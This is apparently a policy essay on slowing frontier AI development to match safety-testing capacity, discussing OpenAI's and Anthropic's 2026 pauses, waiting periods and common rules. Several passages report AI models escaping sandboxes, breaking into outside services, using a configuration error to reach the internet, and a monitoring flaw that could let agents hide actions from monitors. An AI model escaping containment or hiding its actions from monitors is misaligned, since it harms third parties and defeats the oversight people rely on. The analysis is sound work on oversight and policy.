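These ratings cover written commitments rather than practice, so a company with a vague policy might test constantly, and one with a precise schedule might rush every test. Anthropic's score may also no longer apply, because it is based on a policy the company has since replaced. To judge whether a schedule is realistic, outsiders would also need to know how long a round of testing takes and how many people it requires.

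Frameworks were no better at specifying when test results should stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

No frontier developer appears to publish the size or age of its triage backlog, the time from a finding to its verified fix, the share of fixes that fail, or how much of each step's capacity is in use. Bodkin and colleagues also found none that publishes a measure of how well staff understand AI-generated work. Anthropic's dashboard for Project Glasswing comes closest, but it counts flaws found, reviewed and patched in other organisations' software. The invented company could truthfully report 120 lasting fixes in its system card without mentioning the 200 findings that nobody had examined.

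Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A list of unfixed failures would help attackers, and Chan and colleagues expect data on missed defects to be sensitive because it could expose weak oversight. They suggest that governments collect some of the other measures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. But a median lead time, or the number of findings left unexamined at release, would help an attacker very little.

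## Slowing development to match testing capacity

Goldratt advised managers to use a bottleneck fully, hold other work to its pace, and then expand its capacity. For an AI company, holding other work back means training or releasing models later, which puts it at a disadvantage if competitors carry on. OpenAI nevertheless slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns.

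A single pause in development lets testers catch up, but they fall behind again if development resumes at its old pace. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four weeks, and each model needs six weeks of testing. After 12 weeks, the testers have a six-week backlog. A six-week pause clears it, but 12 weeks after development resumes, the backlog is six weeks again. To avoid a backlog, the company would have to finish a model only every six weeks, increase its testing capacity by half, or make each round of testing a third shorter. A pause is therefore most useful if the company uses it to expand its testing capacity.

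### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code. It then checked each workload (a training run, an evaluation or another computing job) to decide whether to resume it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

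The new rules made secure computing environments a bottleneck. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes and tighter control of network connections, with the strictest requirements for Astra and for cyber work. As of 18 August, engineers had not yet moved many Astra workloads into environments that met the new standard. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

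Engineers moved safety and alignment workloads first, which is a sensible use of their limited capacity. Suppose 40 workloads are waiting, ten of them for safety, and engineers can secure four a week. In random order, the average workload of either kind is ready after about 5.1 weeks. If the safety workloads go first, their average falls to 1.4 weeks, while the average for the other 30 rises to 6.4. Securing all 40 takes ten weeks either way. Without such a rule, a pause could delay the safety tests that the company needs before it can restart.

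OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The second pause began 23 days after that restart, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. This time it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models, stopped its own staff from using them, and sent teams of AI agents to attack the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured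 its own services. These let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

That pause has therefore ended, at least for reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. Some confusion remained in late November, when OpenAI cited the pause as a sacrifice it had made for safety. TechCrunch asked the company whether the pause was still in effect, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

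The September incident is good evidence that the August repairs were incomplete. The search that followed seems to have been more thorough, but most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

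### Enlarging the bottleneck at OpenAI

OpenAI used the September pause to repair faults and to change how it trains models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing without touching live websites. Once engineers have built such a world, many training runs can share it, so it should be easier to expand than a system in which staff must judge whether each run may use the internet.

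However, not every test works well offline. OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The remaining evaluations may become the next bottleneck, because a test of how an agent treats real websites is less realistic on stored copies. OpenAI plans to stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained which safeguards would be enough.

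Security also uses computing power that could otherwise run tests, including the roughly 20% extra that OpenAI uses for monitoring. It also needs staff, and the evidence on staffing is mixed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. But *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, also left around then. Engineers from other teams can help secure a computing cluster, but they can't quickly replace people who know how to judge whether a model is dangerous.

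In August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which links a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it needs. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required protections during development for any model at the Critical level, even one that the company did not plan to release. The rule applied only to Astra, the one model OpenAI had rated Critical, which had no part in the July incident. The models that broke into Hugging Face were therefore able to harm outsiders without triggering the rule.

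OpenAI has since described parts of a replacement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI admitted that these requirements slow its releases, and it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December, so outsiders can't tell which of these practices it has committed to keep.

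### Anthropic's partial stops

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the two companies seemed to have switched roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew that promise in February.

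On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers to improve alignment and security. This is consistent with its earlier argument, which was about a full pause. If only certain environments are dangerous, stopping those disrupts less work than a full pause and lets other safety research continue. But a company can stop only the environments it knows to be dangerous, and Anthropic's models had reached real systems during tests because staff had mistakenly given them internet access.

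Halting evaluations reduces testing capacity. If a company stops its cyber tests for three weeks but keeps training the model, testers return to a more capable model and a three-week backlog. To match development to testing, the company would need to slow training as well.

Anthropic moved closer to that in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how the company was using the time. It had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and was training sensitive models on isolated clusters. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to security, monitoring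 and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Some of them may be among the 150 from August, so adding the figures could count people twice. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

Moving staff from capabilities work to safety slows development and increases safety capacity at the same time. Suppose a company has 600 engineers working on capabilities and 200 on safety. Moving 150 of them cuts the capabilities group by 25% and increases the safety group by 75%, so the ratio falls from 3:1 to about 1.3:1. The real effect would be smaller at first, because people need time to learn a new job. It would also depend on whether the bottleneck is engineering or expert judgement.

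The delay looks small compared with the recent acceleration in development. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all development stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, or 77% more than in the previous year. If each step in ability needs the same amount of testing, Anthropic would need 77% more testing capacity to keep up.

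### Testing during training

One proposal is to test models throughout training instead of mainly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for this 18 months before the Hugging Face incident. A company can misuse an unreleased model, the model can act against its developers while they use it internally, and thieves can steal its weights. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR accepted that such tests prevent many other harms, but wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training and check for dangerous abilities earlier.

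The July incident made this argument much stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm". Amodei has since proposed that the law require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use.

More frequent tests would reveal a dangerous ability sooner, but they take up more of the testers' time. In a hypothetical example, each round of tests takes two days, and a dangerous ability appears at a random point in training. If the tests always detect it, the company learns of it, on average, two days plus half the interval between rounds after it appears.

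| Interval between tests | Rounds of tests | Days of testing | Average delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1 | 2 | 32 days |
| 20 days | 3 | 6 | 12 days |
| 10 days | 6 | 12 | 7 days |
| 5 days | 12 | 24 | 4.5 days |

The first few extra rounds are clearly worthwhile, but going from six to 12 takes another 12 days of testing and saves only two and a half days. At that point, the company would do better to make each test faster.

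Early results can be hard to interpret. A model halfway through training may not have finished its safety training, so its bad behaviour may be a poor guide to how the final version will behave. This is less of a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, since an ability can do harm before a model has learned to restrain it. A model that passes an early test may also fail after further training, so early tests add to the total work and replace little of the testing needed before release.

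Tests can also be dangerous, as events in July showed. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that people will struggle to build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. Developers therefore need secure environments before they can safely test more often, and in August OpenAI had too few.

### A waiting period before models help to build models

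Amodei's November essay also proposed a fixed waiting period before developers use a new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic already makes its staff wait 14 days after training a model more capable than its existing ones, though they can use it for safety work at once. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website. The rule, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next one.

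Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the speed the old model allows. Researchers keep using the old model during the waiting period, then work faster with the new one. The table shows how many days the next model would take.

| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 80 | 85 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 times as fast | 40 | 49 | 80 | 100 |
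| 10 times as fast | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

When models speed up research only moderately, a 14-day wait delays the company by less than a week. If they made research ten times faster, a company without a waiting period could produce a new model every 12 days, far too quickly to run most of the tests described in earlier sections. A 60-day wait would lengthen that cycle to 66 days. The rule therefore causes a modest delay now and guards against a much faster cycle later, which is a good reason to adopt it before it is urgently needed.

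Fourteen days is short for testing, though, because it includes only about ten business days. Both the EU's code of practice and the AEF-1 standard suggest at least 20 business days for many evaluations, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Sixty days include about 43 business days, which is enough for expert red-teaming and perhaps one round of fixes and retesting.

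A waiting period also doesn't ensure that anyone does the testing. If the biology specialists are busy with the previous model for the first 50 days of a 60-day wait, they have ten days left for the new one. A company could even spend the whole period on other work. The exemption for safety work makes the time more useful, since researchers can study the new model and use it to test itself. But it also gives teams a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work, and the two often overlap. Better training data, for example, may make a model both safer and more capable.

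OpenAI's September pause lasted until engineers had fixed the weaknesses they found, rather than until a set date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because it has to. Tying the length of a pause to the work required gives the company a reason to search less thoroughly, because each new finding extends the pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length of pacing efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment.

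It would help to combine the two rules, for example by requiring a company to wait at least 60 days and complete a list of tests agreed in advance. The minimum wait would remove the reward for finishing early, and the list would stop the company from letting the time pass without testing. Outside evaluators would need to check that the company had completed the tests properly, which again requires specialists who are scarce.

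### What counts as a new model

Any rule that applies to new models encourages companies to present them as updates to old ones. Suppose the waiting period applies when a model scores at least five points more than its predecessor on a capability index. A company could release four updates of four points each and gain 16 points without waiting. It could also train one model continuously and call each checkpoint a minor version. Companies already make frequent updates for good reasons, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had split a release to avoid the rule.

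Comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period would solve part of this problem. The second and fourth updates would then each be eight points ahead and trigger a wait. The company and its regulator would still need a measure of ability that both trust.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity, along with other evaluations, as a basis for setting such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

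perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better. The measure is cheap, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of puzzles does.

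According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Perplexity might catch a large new pretraining run that a company had called a minor update, but a company could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools without changing its perplexity.

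### The case for pacing

The simplest reason to slow development is that a company can do it immediately, whereas training a specialist takes years and building a new benchmark or secure cluster takes weeks or months. If testers are already behind, slowing development is the only quick way to keep them from falling further behind.

Delay also does less harm than some of the failures it could prevent, because a company can make up for a late release but can't recall stolen weights or undo an attack. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. People who object to outsiders bearing such harm have a strong argument for slowing down, even if the expected damage to OpenAI is small.

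There is also some evidence that companies can use the time well. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI found real weaknesses and made repairs. One weakness was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February but hadn't released a new version. They did so after OpenAI reported the danger, which also protected people outside the company. This is only one case, and OpenAI might have found the same flaws without pausing, but its staff would then have been repairing the environments while frontier models were still running in them.

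Investors may tolerate a delay better than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. A one-day rise is weak evidence because other news could have caused it, but the announcement did not set off a sell-off that day.

### The case against pacing

The most serious objection is that a careful company may slow down while a less careful one does not. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use almost half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If the most cautious developer falls behind, it may lose customers, staff and influence over the industry's standards, and a company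 with weaker safeguards may have the most capable model.

This objection is weaker when several developers slow down together or when a company has a long lead. It also assumes that a less careful rival would not have to stop after its own accident. But it is a good reason to doubt that voluntary pauses can last long. Amodei argues only for a slower pace. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

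Delays also hurt people who would use a model for good. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, which helps defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. Attackers with another powerful model would not be delayed. How much a delay hurts defenders depends on whether they are held back more by finding flaws or by fixing them. Volunteer maintainers in Project Glasswing already receive many more reports than they can handle, so a model that finds more flaws would mostly add to their backlog. Companies that own their software fix flaws much faster and would lose more from the delay.

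Slowing only the public release may increase some risks. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can keep using the model to build a more powerful one, while outsiders have less chance to study it or prepare for it. The post's examples include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for more than four months. The author wrote the post quickly and says they could easily change their mind, but the warning applies directly to Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new frontier releases. The delay to pretraining and the 14-day rule only partly address this concern, because smaller research projects continue and older models can still help with them.

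A pause can also create problems when it ends. If a company restarts 40 workloads on the same day, their results reach the triage team together, and this uneven flow of work makes the queue longer. OpenAI partly avoided this in August by clearing its workloads one at a time. A pause also does little for problems that time alone won't solve, such as a model that recognises every test.

### Common rules

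Both companies say that common rules would make it easier to be careful. OpenAI complained that it had to decide on its pause without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or release of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities.

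Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator and ignores how the public would control officials with the power to stop AI development. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep out competitors. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies at first but burden any newcomer that caught up. A regulator would also need its own experts to decide whether to extend a waiting period, and would probably have to hire them from the same small group that developers and outside testers hire from.

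An American law would not bind developers in China. In the waiting-period example, a 60-day wait adds 20 days to the development of each new model if models make research 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month American lead would last for about nine models. If models make research three times as fast, the wait adds 40 days and the lead would be gone before the fifth model. These figures assume that Chinese developers never wait and that they advance as fast as American developers would without the rule. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, but for a shared waiting period, each side would need a way to check when the other had finished training a model.
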